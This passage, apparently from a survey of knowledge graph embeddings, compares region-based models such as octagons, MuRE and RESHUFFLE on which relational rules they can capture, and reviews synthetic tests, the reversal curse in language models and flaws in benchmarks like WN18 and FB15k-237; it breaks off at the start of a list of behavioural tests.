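Octagon embeddings avoid the problem by fixing the angles. Each region has a lower and an upper bound on four quantities: x, y, y − x and x + y. All its sides are therefore horizontal, vertical or at 45 degrees, and some of the eight may be missing, as in the pentagon above. Composing two octagons always gives another octagon, and so does intersecting them. The new bounds come from short formulas. The upper bound on y − x, for instance, is the smallest of three numbers:

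- the sum of the two old upper bounds on y − x
- the second region's upper bound on y minus the first region's lower bound on x
- the second region's upper bound on x + y minus the first region's lower bound on x + y

For "grandparent of" these are 1 + 1 = 2, 3 − 0 = 3 and 5 − 0 = 5, so the bound is 2.

The bounds on x + y are for symmetric relations such as marriage. Without them, a region that accepts both (x, y) and (y, x) must also accept (x, x), which would make each person in a couple their own spouse. If Nora is at 0 and Tom is at 1, requiring x + y = 1 accepts the marriage in both directions and rejects (0, 0) and (1, 1). On WN18RR, the three versions trained without these bounds had a Hits@1 between 0.016 and 0.019, while the two versions with them reached 0.436.

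ExpressivE usually scores somewhat higher than octagons on the benchmarks, but it seems to make little use of its free angles. In trained ExpressivE models, most of the slopes were close to −1, 0 or 1, which are the slopes an octagon allows.

### Regular rules

A closed-path rule is regular if all its relations are different, as in "has mother" followed by "has father" implies "mother's father". The main theorem about octagons applies when every closed-path rule that a set of rules entails is either regular or of the trivial form "r implies r". In that case, some octagon embedding captures all the closed-path rules that the set entails and no others.

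The condition means that no relation can help to imply itself, even through several rules. The proof can therefore work through the relations in order. It starts each relation with a small octagon and enlarges the octagon of each rule head until it contains the composed region of the rule body. It also arranges for at least one coordinate to violate each closed-path rule that the set does not entail.

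The grandparent rule is not regular, because "parent of" appears twice. This exclusion is necessary for some sets. Take two rules:

parent of, then parent of ⇒ grandparent of

grandparent of, then grandparent of ⇒ great-great-grandparent of

Every octagon embedding that captures both also captures a composition rule that they do not entail. Suppose first that some coordinate always places children strictly above their parents, or always strictly below. Octagons are bounded, so no vectors can satisfy a long enough chain of parents. The embedding therefore captures any rule that has such a chain as its body, including the rule that the person at its start is a grandparent of the person at its end. If instead no coordinate forces a move in one direction, four steps can connect any pair that two steps can, so every grandparent counts as a great-great-grandparent. The region for "parent of" above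 is an example of this second case, since it lets a child have the same number as the parent.

The theorem also does not cover rules that use a relation backwards. Many predictions depend on such rules. For example, if two people play for the same team and one plays basketball, the other probably does too. This rule follows "plays for team" from one person to the team, follows the same relation backwards to the teammate, and then follows "plays sport", which is also the relation in the rule head.

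### MuRE

Octagons have eight parameters per plane, and one might expect their results to depend on this flexibility. Charpenay and Schockaert show that a much simpler model can match them. MuRE scales the head entity's vector as DistMult does and then shifts it as TransE does. In the version with regions, each plane has one band with an adjustable slope:

u⁻ ≤ λy − x ≤ u⁺

This takes three parameters, u⁻, u⁺ and λ. A MuRE region embedding consists of a set Z of permitted entity vectors, a vector in Z for every entity, and one band per plane for every relation. A rule only has to hold for the vectors in Z to be captured.

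For a positive λ₁, composing two bands gives:

u₁⁻ + λ₁u₂⁻ ≤ λ₁λ₂z − x ≤ u₁⁺ + λ₁u₂⁺

The first relation's scale multiplies the second relation's bounds, so the order of composition can matter. Let "has mother" be 0 ≤ 2y − x ≤ 1 and "has father" be 1 ≤ 3y − x ≤ 2. A mother's father satisfies 2 ≤ 6z − x ≤ 5, while a father's mother satisfies 1 ≤ 6z − x ≤ 5.

Charpenay and Schockaert prove three positive results:

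- **Any graph.** For every knowledge graph, some MuRE region embedding accepts exactly its triples. Their construction uses two coordinates for every combination of an entity and a relation.
- **Regular rules.** If Z is bounded in every coordinate, MuRE regions can capture a set of closed-path rules and nothing beyond what it entails, under the same condition as for octagons.
- **Rules about one pair of entities.** MuRE regions can do the same for any set of hierarchy, intersection, symmetry and inversion rules. Here Z can be unbounded, and bands with λ = 1 are enough.

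The third result may be surprising, since TransE uses the same bands. TransE cannot represent hierarchy when facts have to fit exactly, but bands can represent it because a narrow band can lie inside a wide one.

The second result needs a bounded Z. Three regular rules illustrate why: a mother is an ancestor, a father is an ancestor, and a mother's father is an ancestor. If vectors can lie anywhere, one endless band fits inside another only if the two are parallel, so all three relations need the same λ. Composition multiplies the scales, which requires λ² = λ, so λ is 1 or 0. If λ is 1, the bounds add up and the order of composition makes no difference. If λ is 0, the bands restrict only the head entity, so any chain that starts with "has father" falls inside "has ancestor". Either way, the embedding also captures the rule that a father's mother is an ancestor. This rule happens to be true,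 but the embedding would add the reversed rule for any three relations arranged like this, whatever they mean.

Bands with different slopes can nest within a bounded square. If x and y are between 0 and 1, every pair with y ≤ x/2 also has y ≤ x. This fails outside the square, for example at x = −2 and y = −1. The proof relies on such pairs of slopes and needs only two parameters per plane.

### Limits of the MuRE results

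Symmetric relations are harder to combine with chains. A band is its own mirror image only if λ = 1 and its bounds are equal and opposite, or if λ = −1. The order of two symmetric relations matters only in planes where both have λ = −1 and each therefore acts as a reflection. A symmetric relation that is also transitive, such as "lives with", cannot have λ = −1, so its order with another symmetric relation, such as "friend of", makes no difference. MuRE regions therefore cannot capture a rule about a housemate's friends without also capturing it for a friend's housemates. In Charpenay and Schockaert's tests on generated graphs, models that compare different coordinates overtook MuRE when a three-step rule joined symmetric relations.

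They also write that MuRE regions can capture transitivity only approximately. The algebra confirms this for unbounded vectors. With λ = 1, two steps double both bounds, and the doubled band fits inside the original only if both bounds are zero, which makes the two entities' numbers equal. With λ = 0, the band does not depend on the tail entity. A bounded Z allows more than their statement suggests. For example, if all numbers are between 0 and 1, the region y ≤ x/2 is exactly transitive, since y ≤ x/2 and z ≤ y/2 give z ≤ x/4 ≤ x/2. Their theorem does not settle whether an embedding can capture such a relation as part of a larger set of rules without also capturing rules outside the set, because transitivity is not a regular rule.

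Charpenay and Schockaert describe their results as lower bounds, so MuRE regions may be able to capture further kinds of rule sets. MuRE matches what researchers have proved about the more complex octagon and parallelogram models, but those models may be able to capture some rule sets that MuRE regions cannot.

The theorems also provide little insight into training. Charpenay and Schockaert point out that the construction for regular rules involves very small constants, which would be hard for a model to learn. Its size is another obstacle, since it uses one coordinate for every way of assigning each of n relations a number from 0 to n. For eight relations, that is 9⁸, or about 43 million coordinates, while the octagon proof uses about 17 trillion. Smaller embeddings may exist, but neither proof provides one.

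### Ordering constraints across coordinates

Pavlović and colleagues attribute the limits of these models to the separate planes, in which the first coordinate of one entity meets only the first coordinate of the other. Their model, RESHUFFLE, compares different coordinates, and it asks only which of two numbers is larger. Suppose each entity has three numbers:

- "Has mother" requires the head entity's first number to be at most the tail entity's second.
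- "Has father" requires the head entity's second number to be at most the tail entity's third.
- "Mother's father" requires the head entity's first number to be at most the tail entity's third.

If Nora is Mia's mother and Karl is Nora's father, then Mia's first number is at most Nora's second, which is at most Karl's third. So Mia's first number is at most Karl's third, as "mother's father" requires. If instead Tom is Mia's father and Rosa is Tom's mother, the comparisons do not connect, because "has father" uses Tom's third number and "has mother" uses his first, so nothing follows about Mia and Rosa.

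The constraints form a small graph, with a node for each coordinate and an arrow for each comparison, labelled with its relation. The embedding captures a rule if every arrow for the rule's head has a path labelled with the rule's body between the same two nodes.

A graph neural network computes the entity vectors. They start out random, and in each round the network raises any number that is too low for a known triple. Once the numbers stop changing, the vectors satisfy all the known triples and everything the rules derive from them. A triple that does not follow can still be satisfied by chance. Giving each entity enough independent random copies of its numbers makes this arbitrarily unlikely, so "no others" holds only with high probability.

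In exchange, RESHUFFLE can handle repeated relations. Pavlović and colleagues prove that it can capture any set of two-step rules in which the second relation of a rule body is never the head of a rule. Examples include the grandparent rule and the rule that an ancestor of someone's parent is also that person's ancestor. The ancestor rule meets the condition even though "ancestor of" appears in both its body and its head, because the second relation in its body is "parent of".

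Some sets of rules still cannot be captured. One example is the rule that the children of two people of the same generation are also of the same generation. Applying it repeatedly means going up through some number of parents and down through the same number of children, and a graph with finitely many nodes cannot keep count when that number has no limit. Pavlović and colleagues use formal language theory to prove the general result that, for each relation, the chains that imply it must form a pattern that a machine with finite memory can recognise.

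This limit matters less if derivations are short. Given any set of closed-path rules, RESHUFFLE can capture what follows from them within any fixed number of inference steps. The two grandparent rules that octagons cannot capture need at most three steps, two to derive the grandparents and one to combine them. A graph neural network has a fixed number of layers, so it could not carry out longer derivations anyway.

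### Recent work on regions and faithfulness

*CORE* (2026) places box-like regions on a torus, where each coordinate wraps around like an angle. This is meant to improve training, because regions with absolute boundaries can leave a model with almost no gradient to learn from. *BoxLitE* (2026) uses convex optimisation to find a "faithful" embedding of a knowledge base (a set of facts and rules). An embedding is faithful if, once the training loss reaches zero, it satisfies the facts and rules and reproduces what they entail.

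Even a faithful embedding can rank answers badly. Rules leave many facts open, neither implying them nor ruling them out, and a useful ranking should place these above facts that contradict the rules. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) points out that a faithful embedding may still rank an open fact no higher than a contradictory one. It proposes judging the order of the scores by comparing it with the share of logically possible situations in which each candidate fact is true.

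## Do embeddings learn a pattern from data built to require it?

A wrong prediction on a real graph is hard to interpret because the rule may have exceptions, the supporting facts may be missing, or the model may have failed to learn the rule. Correct predictions can also mislead. For example, a model can recover a "verb group" triple from its reverse without composing relations. Generated data removes much of this uncertainty. Researchers choose a rule, generate facts that obey it without exception, and hold out facts that follow from the rest. A program that applies the rule then gets the best possible score, so if a model scores lower, the cause is the model or its training.

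### Relations with known properties

Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning*, built such tests to find where models fail. They started with single relations among 50 entities, each a 50 × 50 table of random true and false cells that they edited until a chosen property held everywhere. To make a relation symmetric, for example, they copied each cell above the diagonal to its mirror image. They kept only tables with about half the cells true, and covered 13 combinations of reflexivity, symmetry, antisymmetry and transitivity.

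The models trained on 80% of the cells, including false ones, so they didn't need generated negatives. The measure was average precision, which is 1 if every true test fact scores above every false one. The comparison also included CP, which gives each entity two unrelated vectors (one as head entity, one as tail entity), and the F model, which has one vector for each pair of entities.

| Model | Symmetric | Antisymmetric | Transitive, not symmetric |
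|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| RESCAL | Learned, less well than ComplEx | Learned, less well than ComplEx | Learned |
| TransE | Learned | Failed | Learned |
| DistMult | Learned | Failed | Failed |
| CP | Failed | Failed | Learned |
| F model | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Reflexivity made almost no difference. DistMult's failures come from its symmetric score, and the F model has only a random vector for any pair it hasn't seen. CP fails on symmetry because nothing connects an entity's two vectors. TransE learned the symmetric relation by shrinking its shift to zero, which does no harm when the graph has only one relation.

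TransE's failure on antisymmetry is more surprising, since any nonzero shift gives an antisymmetric relation when facts fit exactly. Geometry may explain the failure. With Euclidean distance, one of the two distances that Trouillon and colleagues tried, TransE scores (a, r, b) above (b, r, a) only if **r** · **a** is less than **r** · **b**. It can therefore get the direction of every pair right only if all the directions follow a single ordering of the entities. A random antisymmetric relation contains loops, in which a leads to b, b to c and c back to a, and no ordering fits a loop. Adding transitivity removes the loops and turns the relation into a ranking of the 50 entities, which TransE predicted almost perfectly.

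The amount of data needed also depended on the property. A symmetric test fact follows only from its own reverse. With 10% of the cells for validation, that reverse is available about 90% of the time when 80% are used for training, but only about 20% of the time when 10% are, so even a perfect reasoner loses accuracy. ComplEx, DistMult and TransE stayed about as close to a perfect reasoner's accuracy as before, while RESCAL fell further behind. Transitive relations needed much less data. Every model that learned them from 80% of the cells could also learn them from 20%, and RESCAL stayed perfect at 10%.

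Transitive relations are easy to learn because a few coordinates describe them. A ranking, for instance, needs only one number per entity. Composition algebra can't explain the models' success, since ComplEx has no such algebra and an exact fit to a transitive relation in TransE requires a zero shift. The models found entity vectors for which the rule holds, which is a weaker result than finding relation parameters that guarantee it.

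### Family trees

A second experiment by Trouillon and colleagues came closer to testing the guarantee. They generated five unconnected families of 23 people over three generations, with 17 relations. Four of these, "mother", "father", "son" and "daughter", are enough to work out the other 13, such as "grandfather", "niece" and "cousin". They divided the data in three ways, each giving the models different training data.

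- **Random split.** The models see a random share of all facts. With 80%, only ComplEx and RESCAL were nearly perfect. With 10%, RESCAL and TransE overtook ComplEx.
- **Evidence split.** The models see every fact about the four basic relations and a share of the rest. Rules alone would give a perfect score, but when the share was 10% or 20%, all the models fell well short of it.
- **Family split.** The models see four complete families, the basic relations of the fifth, and a share of the fifth family's other facts. RESCAL reached an average precision of at least 0.9 even when that share was 10%. When it was zero, every model failed, though RESCAL and TransE did less badly than the others.

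In the evidence split, the basic relations greatly outnumber the others when the share is small, which might bias the entity vectors. Reweighting the facts to correct for this lowered average precision by about 0.1, so the imbalance probably wasn't the cause.

Trouillon and colleagues suggest that TransE performs well with little data because it gives high scores to pairs of people from the same family. But every training and test fact links people from the same family, so this alone can't separate true facts from false ones.

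The family split is most revealing at a share of zero. The "grandfather" vector was trained only with people from the first four families, and the fifth family's vectors only with the four basic relations, so the two were never fitted to each other. The model can predict correctly only if its relation parameters encode that a father's father is a grandfather. With even a few "grandfather" facts from the fifth family, training can adjust the entity vectors instead, and scores recover. Most of what these models learned about families was therefore in the entity vectors.

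### One composition rule

Charpenay and Schockaert generated three datasets to test chains directly, each with 750 entities. For the first, they sampled random triples for relations r and s and applied a single rule:

r(X, Y) ∧ s(Y, Z) ⇒ t(X, Z)

They put half of the resulting t triples, about 220, in the training set and held out the rest. The second dataset makes r and t symmetric. The third has a three-step rule in which r, s and t together imply u, and every relation except s is symmetric. The table gives the MRR on the held-out triples. A bias here is a number added to the score, and in distance-based models it acts as the cutoff for accepting a triple.

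| Model | One rule | Rule with symmetry | Three steps with symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.834 | 0.777 | 0.645 |
| MuRE, with a trained bias for each entity | 0.477 | 0.438 | 0.552 |
| Scaling only, with a trained bias for each relation | 0.411 | 0.524 | 0.598 |
| Scaling and translation, with a trained bias for each relation | 0.375 | 0.501 | 0.598 |
| Translation only, with a trained bias for each relation | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.214 |
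| SimplE | 0.071 | 0.190 | 0.372 |
| ComplEx | 0.048 | 0.211 | 0.354 |
| BoxE | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| TransE, with a fixed bias | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.052 |

On the first dataset, the models whose parameters can't encode composition (BoxE, ComplEx and SimplE) did badly, as the theory predicts, all scoring below 0.08. But TransE did worst of all, although it can represent this rule exactly with **r₃** = **r₁** + **r₂**. RotatE adds angles in the same way and scored 0.834. MuRE regions can also capture a rule of this form, but MuRE scored only 0.477. The ability to represent the rule was therefore a poor predictor of success.

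Scaling accounts for most of the gap between 0.164 and 0.375, since the model with scaling alone did at least as well as the one with both scaling and translation. The translation-only model still found roughly the right part of the space, but it rarely singled out the end of the chain. It ranked the correct answer in the top ten for 65.6% of queries, slightly more often than the model with both (61.3%), but ranked it first for only 1.5%, compared with 25.2%.

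The third dataset is weaker evidence about chains. BoxE can't capture any rule that chains relations, yet its MRR of 0.506 is close to MuRE's 0.552. A model can use symmetry instead of the chain to predict a held-out u triple if the reverse triple is in the training set.

### Countries

The Countries dataset is an older test of the same ability. It has only two relations, "neighbour of" and "located in", which link 244 countries, some twenty subregions such as Western Europe, and five regions such as Africa. Models have to predict a country's region. *Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2015) describes three versions, each of which removes more evidence:

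- **S1** removes the test country's region but keeps its subregion. A country in a subregion is in the region that contains it.
- **S2** also removes the subregion, so the model has to use the region of a neighbouring country.
- **S3** also removes the neighbours' regions, which leaves a three-step chain from the country to a neighbour, to the neighbour's subregion and then to the region.

The S2 rule sometimes fails because neighbouring countries can be in different regions, as *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017) points out. Accuracy falls as the chains get harder. *MDE* (2019) lists areas under the precision-recall curve for S1, S2 and S3 of 1.00, 0.72 and 0.52 for DistMult, and 0.97, 0.57 and 0.43 for ComplEx. Sun and colleagues found that RotatE outperformed earlier models, by the widest margin on S3.

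Charpenay and Schockaert used S1 and got a very different ordering. BoxE had the highest MRR, at 0.880, followed by translation with a trained bias for each relation, at 0.853. MuRE reached 0.820, RotatE 0.670, TransE 0.367 and ComplEx 0.016.

BoxE's success suggests that S1 doesn't require composition. Countries form clusters, so a model that places neighbouring countries near each other can guess a country's region from those around it. The random links in the generated datasets form no such clusters, and on those datasets BoxE's score fell to 0.046 while RotatE's rose to 0.834.

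ComplEx's result is weak evidence of what the model can represent. Ranking about 270 entities at random would give an MRR of about 0.023, so ComplEx did worse than chance on a task where *MDE* lists it as nearly perfect. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but that can't explain so large a difference. Charpenay and Schockaert blame the result on their regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, which they consider ineffective on small datasets.

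The two translation models provide a cleaner comparison because, by their formulas, they differ only in whether the bias is fixed or trained for each relation. The bias adds the same number to every candidate answer to a query, so it can affect the ranking only by changing the vectors that training arrives at. Yet training the bias raised the MRR from 0.367 to 0.853 on Countries and from 0.036 to 0.164 on the first generated dataset.

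### Why fitting the facts is not enough

A more recent experiment helps explain how a model can fit every training fact and still fail to learn the rule. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, generated worlds of 1,024 states with actions that lead from one state to another, much like relations that have only one answer for each starting entity. They held out 10% of one action's facts, all of which followed from the rest under a rule such as inversion or composition. Sequence models trained one step at a time fitted their training facts but recovered under 1% of the held-out ones. When the same models were trained to predict the end of a two-step path without being given the middle state, they recovered 96%. Guu and colleagues introduced this kind of training for knowledge graph embeddings in 2015.

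Detkov and Thomson explain the failure with a linear model. Each state s has a vector **x**ₛ, each action a has a matrix **M**ₐ, and a separate matrix **U** turns the result **M**ₐ**x**ₛ into scores for the possible next states. Now replace every **M**ₐ with **GM**ₐ and **U** with **UG**⁻¹, for any invertible matrix **G**. The two changes cancel, so every one-step prediction stays the same:

**UG**⁻¹**GM**ₐ**x**ₛ = **UM**ₐ**x**ₛ

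But the product of two action matrices has changed, so if "left" and "right" undid each other before, they generally no longer do. These solutions fit one-step training equally well, so it doesn't favor the one in which the rule holds.

Distance-based embeddings have less of this freedom, because they compare the transformed head entity with the tail entity's vector, and each entity has the same vector in both roles. CP gives each entity a different vector for each role, which fits its poor results on symmetry. Sharing one vector still isn't sufficient, since TransE does this and scored 0.036.

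Training time may also matter. On inversion, Detkov and Thomson's transformers fitted all the training facts within 1,200 steps but needed 16,000 to recover half of the held-out ones. Charpenay and Schockaert used the same settings for every model and stopped training as soon as Hits@10 on a validation set fell. If embeddings also learn rules late, some of the low scores may be due to stopping too early.

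Even with two-step training, accuracy fell when parents had more than one child and when facts took more steps to derive. When every parent in a generated family tree had one child, a transformer recovered 99% of the held-out facts. It recovered 63% when one parent in ten had a second child, and 3% or less when at least three in four did. In a world where the order of two actions made no difference, accuracy was 95% for facts that followed directly from the training data, 49% for those that needed one intermediate conclusion, and 15% for those that needed two.

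### Language models and the reversal curse

Language models have a related problem with inversion. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For facts in this form, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. Adding paraphrases or other facts stated in both orders didn't help. The failure concerns facts learned during training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models easily reverse a fact given in the prompt.

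An embedding avoids the simplest form of this problem because it uses the same score for (Hawthorne, composer of, Abyssal Melodies) whether the query is for the composer or the work. It has to learn inversion only when the reverse direction is a separate relation.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that a simplified one-layer transformer trained only on forward facts gives all candidate answers to a reversed question the same score, even though they set the reverse relation's vector to the negative of the forward one, which is TransE's condition for inversion. The model lacks a link between an entity as a question and the same entity as an answer. Adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data supplies that link without revealing any reversed fact. They prove that this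 is enough for the simplified model to answer reversed questions. In a pretrained model with a billion parameters, it raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

Some language models develop the same relation structure as embeddings. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. They withheld every "father" and "mother" fact for half of the families. All 27 models fitted the training data perfectly, but those trained with little weight decay, which penalises large parameters, failed on the withheld facts. With more weight decay, some models were almost perfect on these facts while others still failed, depending on the random seed.

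Kim and colleagues compared a successful model with a failed one by fitting a RESCAL-style matrix for each relation to the vectors each model computed for people. In the middle layers of the successful model, these matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time, against a chance level of one in three. A single shift per relation, as in TransE, did little better than chance. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave a good matrix for "wife", and multiplying those for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father". The failed model had no such structure.

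The task resembles the family split in which every embedding failed, but the transformers had 500 complete families to learn from instead of four. They also compute every person's vector with the same network, whereas an embedding model learns each vector separately. Trouillon and colleagues had proposed sharing parameters between entities as a remedy. Kim and colleagues caution that their models were trained on clean, invented data, and that large pretrained models may store relations differently.

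A model that can answer reversed questions may still have learned each direction as a separate fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence, so that a model learns to predict them from the words on both sides. The models seemed to store the two directions separately, and they could reverse a fact only if training had required them to predict its first entity. The families in Kim and colleagues' data meet that condition, because each person is the answer to some training facts and the subject of others.

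## What do the standard benchmarks show about each pattern?

A test fact from Freebase or WordNet need not follow from any rule, unlike a held-out fact in generated data. A model may rank it highly because the model applies a pattern, because the answer is a popular entity, or because the training set contains almost the same fact. Researchers noticed the problem of near-duplicate facts first, in relations that reverse each other.

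### Inverse relations in WN18 and FB15k

WN18 contains both "hypernym" and "hyponym". If (dog, hypernym, animal) is in the test set, (animal, hyponym, dog) is probably in the training set, and a model only has to reverse it. Toutanova and Chen pointed out this leak in *Observed versus Latent Features for Knowledge Base and Text Inference* (2015). Dettmers and colleagues reported 94% leakage for WN18 and 81% for FB15k.

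To show how much the leak mattered, Dettmers and colleagues wrote a program that only reverses facts. It searches the training set for pairs of relations where a fact in one nearly always comes with the reversed fact in the other. For each test fact, if reversing a known fact gives the answer, the program ranks that answer at or near the top. Otherwise, it assigns a random rank.

| Dataset | MRR of the reversal program |
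|---|---|
| WN18 | 0.963 |
| FB15k | 0.660 |
| WN18RR | 0.35 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.01 |

On the two older datasets, these scores were similar to those of the best embeddings of the time. Early comparisons on WN18 therefore measured mostly how well a model handles inversion. ComplEx's lead over DistMult on "hypernym" is good evidence that it handles inversion better, but weak evidence that it is better at link prediction in general. Duplicate relations cause a similar problem. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* reports that most triples in WN18 and FB15k belong to reverse or duplicate relations, and YAGO3-10 also has many duplicates.

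WN18 has seven pairs of inverse relations and four other relations. To remove the leak, Dettmers and colleagues kept one relation from each pair, which left the 11 relations of WN18RR. The four unpaired relations include symmetric ones such as "derivationally related form", which is why the reversal program still reaches 0.35 on WN18RR.

To make FB15k-237, Toutanova and Chen removed inverse relations and deleted every validation and test triple whose two entities were directly linked in the training set. Safavi and Koutra point out that symmetry therefore cannot be tested on FB15k-237, because the reverse of a test fact is never in the training set. Nor can inversion, hierarchy or intersection, since the rule bodies of these patterns link the same two entities as the conclusion. Only a rule that passes through a third entity, such as composition, can lead directly from training facts to a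 test fact.

Safavi and Koutra removed from their CoDEx graphs any relation that shared more than half of its entity pairs with another relation, in the same or the opposite direction. CoDEx can still test symmetry because they did not delete test facts about linked entities.

### Which patterns the benchmarks contain

*A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns* uses AMIE to count the relations that follow from each kind of rule. A rule must reach a minimum confidence under the partial completeness assumption and a minimum head coverage, the share of the conclusion relation's triples that the rule reproduces. The strict setting below requires a confidence of 0.8 and a head coverage of 0.5, and the lenient setting requires 0.2 and 0.1.

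| Pattern | FB15k-237, strict | FB15k-237, lenient | WN18RR, strict | WN18RR, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 26 | 31 | 3 | 3 |
| Inversion | 11 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| Hierarchy | 22 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-step composition | 62 | 185 | 0 | 1 |
| Three-step composition | 147 | 233 | 3 | 10 |

FB15k-237 has about 6,000 rules in the strict setting and WN18RR has ten. The three-step rules in WN18RR have the form of a chain, but their bodies just combine the conclusion relation with two symmetric relations. The study therefore leaves three-step rules out of its later comparisons.

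The two-step rules found in WN18RR are also unusual because the relation in each rule's conclusion also appears in its body. In *On the Effectiveness of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Jøsang, Guimarães and Ozaki (2022) ran AMIE on the six most frequent relations, which cover 95% of the triples, and found ten rules. One is the symmetry of "derivationally related form", with a confidence of 1, and the other nine are two-step chains. Seven of the nine pass a topic from one word sense to a related one. For example, a word sense has the same topic as its more general term, with a confidence of 0.829.

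These nine, like the rule about a sister's brother, do not fit the exact algebra of TransE and RotatE. The rule for "mother's father" does fit, but none of the ten resembles it. A high score on WN18RR is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to compose relations.

In CoDEx's three graphs, the share of triples with a symmetric relation falls as the graphs get larger, from 17.5% in the smallest to 4.0% in the middle one and 3.3% in the largest. The share of triples that take part in a two-step or three-step rule rises from 10.1% to 16.6% and then to 31.8%.

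### Does theoretical support predict better results?

The *Comprehensive Study* trained seven models and compared their results on FB15k-237 test facts, grouped by pattern. Of the three less familiar models, HAKE adds a radius to RotatE's angles so that entities can be on different levels of a hierarchy, DualE combines rotation with translation, and PairRE scales the head and tail entities separately. The table gives the MRR, with a dagger where the model cannot represent the pattern, according to the study.

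| Model | Symmetry | Inversion | Hierarchy | Two-step composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.282† | 0.592 | 0.500† | 0.402 |
| RotatE | 0.277 | 0.590 | 0.485† | 0.407 |
| HAKE | 0.278 | 0.581 | 0.495† | 0.418 |
| DistMult | 0.264 | 0.603† | 0.505† | 0.338† |
| ComplEx | 0.174 | 0.296 | 0.247† | 0.339† |
| DualE | 0.253 | 0.559 | 0.475 | 0.397 |
| PairRE | 0.295 | 0.597 | 0.494 | 0.424 |

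For the first three patterns, whether a model can represent a pattern in theory does not predict how well it scores. DistMult has the best score on inversion, although it cannot distinguish a relation from its inverse. TransE cannot represent symmetry, yet it beats five of the six models that can on that pattern. The study concludes that theoretical support does not guarantee better results, and suggests that overlap between patterns partly explains the mismatch.

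A simpler explanation is the way FB15k-237 was built. The study assigns a test fact to a pattern by its relation alone, whether or not the training set contains the facts that the rule needs. For symmetry, inversion and hierarchy, the training set never contains those facts, so even a model that has learned the rule perfectly can't apply it directly to predict the test facts. Composition is the only one of the four patterns that FB15k-237 can test, and the only one where the results follow the theory. The five models that support composition score between 0.397 and 0.424, compared with 0.338 and 0.339 for the two that don't.

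Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) argue more generally, in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, that the standard benchmarks are a poor test of pattern learning because they divide facts into training and test sets at random. A random division does not ensure that a test fact follows from the training facts under any pattern.

Theory does better where the reverse of a test fact can be in the training set. On the symmetric relations of WN18RR, the *Comprehensive Study* found TransE considerably worse than the other six models. Safavi and Koutra report the MRR for "diplomatic relation", the most frequent symmetric relation in CoDEx:

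| Model | MRR on "diplomatic relation" |
|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.859 |
| ConvE | 0.793 |
| RESCAL | 0.490 |
| TransE | 0.281 |

TransE is again last, as expected. But ConvE, which cannot guarantee symmetry, comes close to ComplEx, while RESCAL, which can, does much worse.

The CoDEx results for composition are harder to reconcile with theory. Safavi and Koutra call TuckER the strongest model for compositional relations. On the most frequent one in the largest graph, "languages spoken, written, or signed", TuckER has an MRR of 0.465, but RESCAL has 0.464, ConvE 0.463 and ComplEx 0.456. These differences are too small to rank the four models. TransE, the only one of the five whose relation vectors compose by addition, is last at 0.385. A country or a native language can have many speakers, so TransE's difficulty with several correct answers may outweigh any advantage in composing relations.

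### Datasets with one pattern each

Sadeghi, Abdul Malik and colleagues, in *Relational Pattern Benchmarking on the Knowledge Graph Link Prediction Task*, tried to isolate the patterns by extracting separate datasets from FB15k and WN18. The 32 datasets cover symmetry, antisymmetry, inversion and hierarchy, but not composition. For each pattern and source, there are four versions that differ in how many test entities also appear in training. Ordinary embeddings need the version in which every test entity appears in training, because an unseen entity has only a random vector. The table gives the MRR for that version of the FB15k datasets.

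| Model | Symmetry | Inversion | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| DistMult | 0.869 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| RotatE | 0.850 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| QuatE | 0.791 | 0.124 | 0.100 |

The symmetry results match the theory, with TransE far behind the other models. The inversion results don't match it, because TransE and RotatE fail almost completely even though both can represent inversion exactly. They also fail on the WN18 inversion dataset, with MRRs of 0.002 and 0.003, respectively.

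Sparse data can't be the whole explanation, since the symmetry datasets are sparse too. One difference is that symmetry depends on the vector of a single relation, whereas inversion requires training to coordinate the vectors of two. Training can coordinate them only if enough entity pairs appear under both relations in the training set, and the train-test split may have left too few. Sadeghi and colleagues also used the same learning rate for all these models, which may have suited some of them badly.

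Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. On the WN18 symmetry dataset, RotatE has an MRR of 0.979 and a Hits@10 of 0.751, but the MRR cannot be higher than about 0.774 if a quarter of the correct answers are outside the top ten. The large gap between TransE and the other models on symmetry is probably reliable, but small differences in these tables are not.

Training can also change how the models rank. Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, reimplemented 21 models and compared them on four datasets, using 24,804 hours of GPU time. They varied the loss function, the training method and the use of reciprocal relations, and found that several architectures could compete with the best when configured carefully. ComplEx, for example, has the lowest scores on three of the four patterns in the *Comprehensive Study*, but after extensive tuning it was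 the best of five models on two of the three CoDEx graphs. Its low inversion score in the *Comprehensive Study* is therefore weak evidence about its scoring function.

### Questions written to test a pattern

Researchers can avoid the limits of a test set by writing their own queries. *Behavioral Testing of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (Ben Rim, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) borrows this idea from software engineering, where testers check a program's responses to chosen inputs. The researchers read through the relations of FB15k-237 and identified ten as symmetric, including spouse, sibling and adjoining location. The training set has 6,220 triples with these relations, of which only 2,520 appear in both directions.

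They then trained six models and ran four tests:

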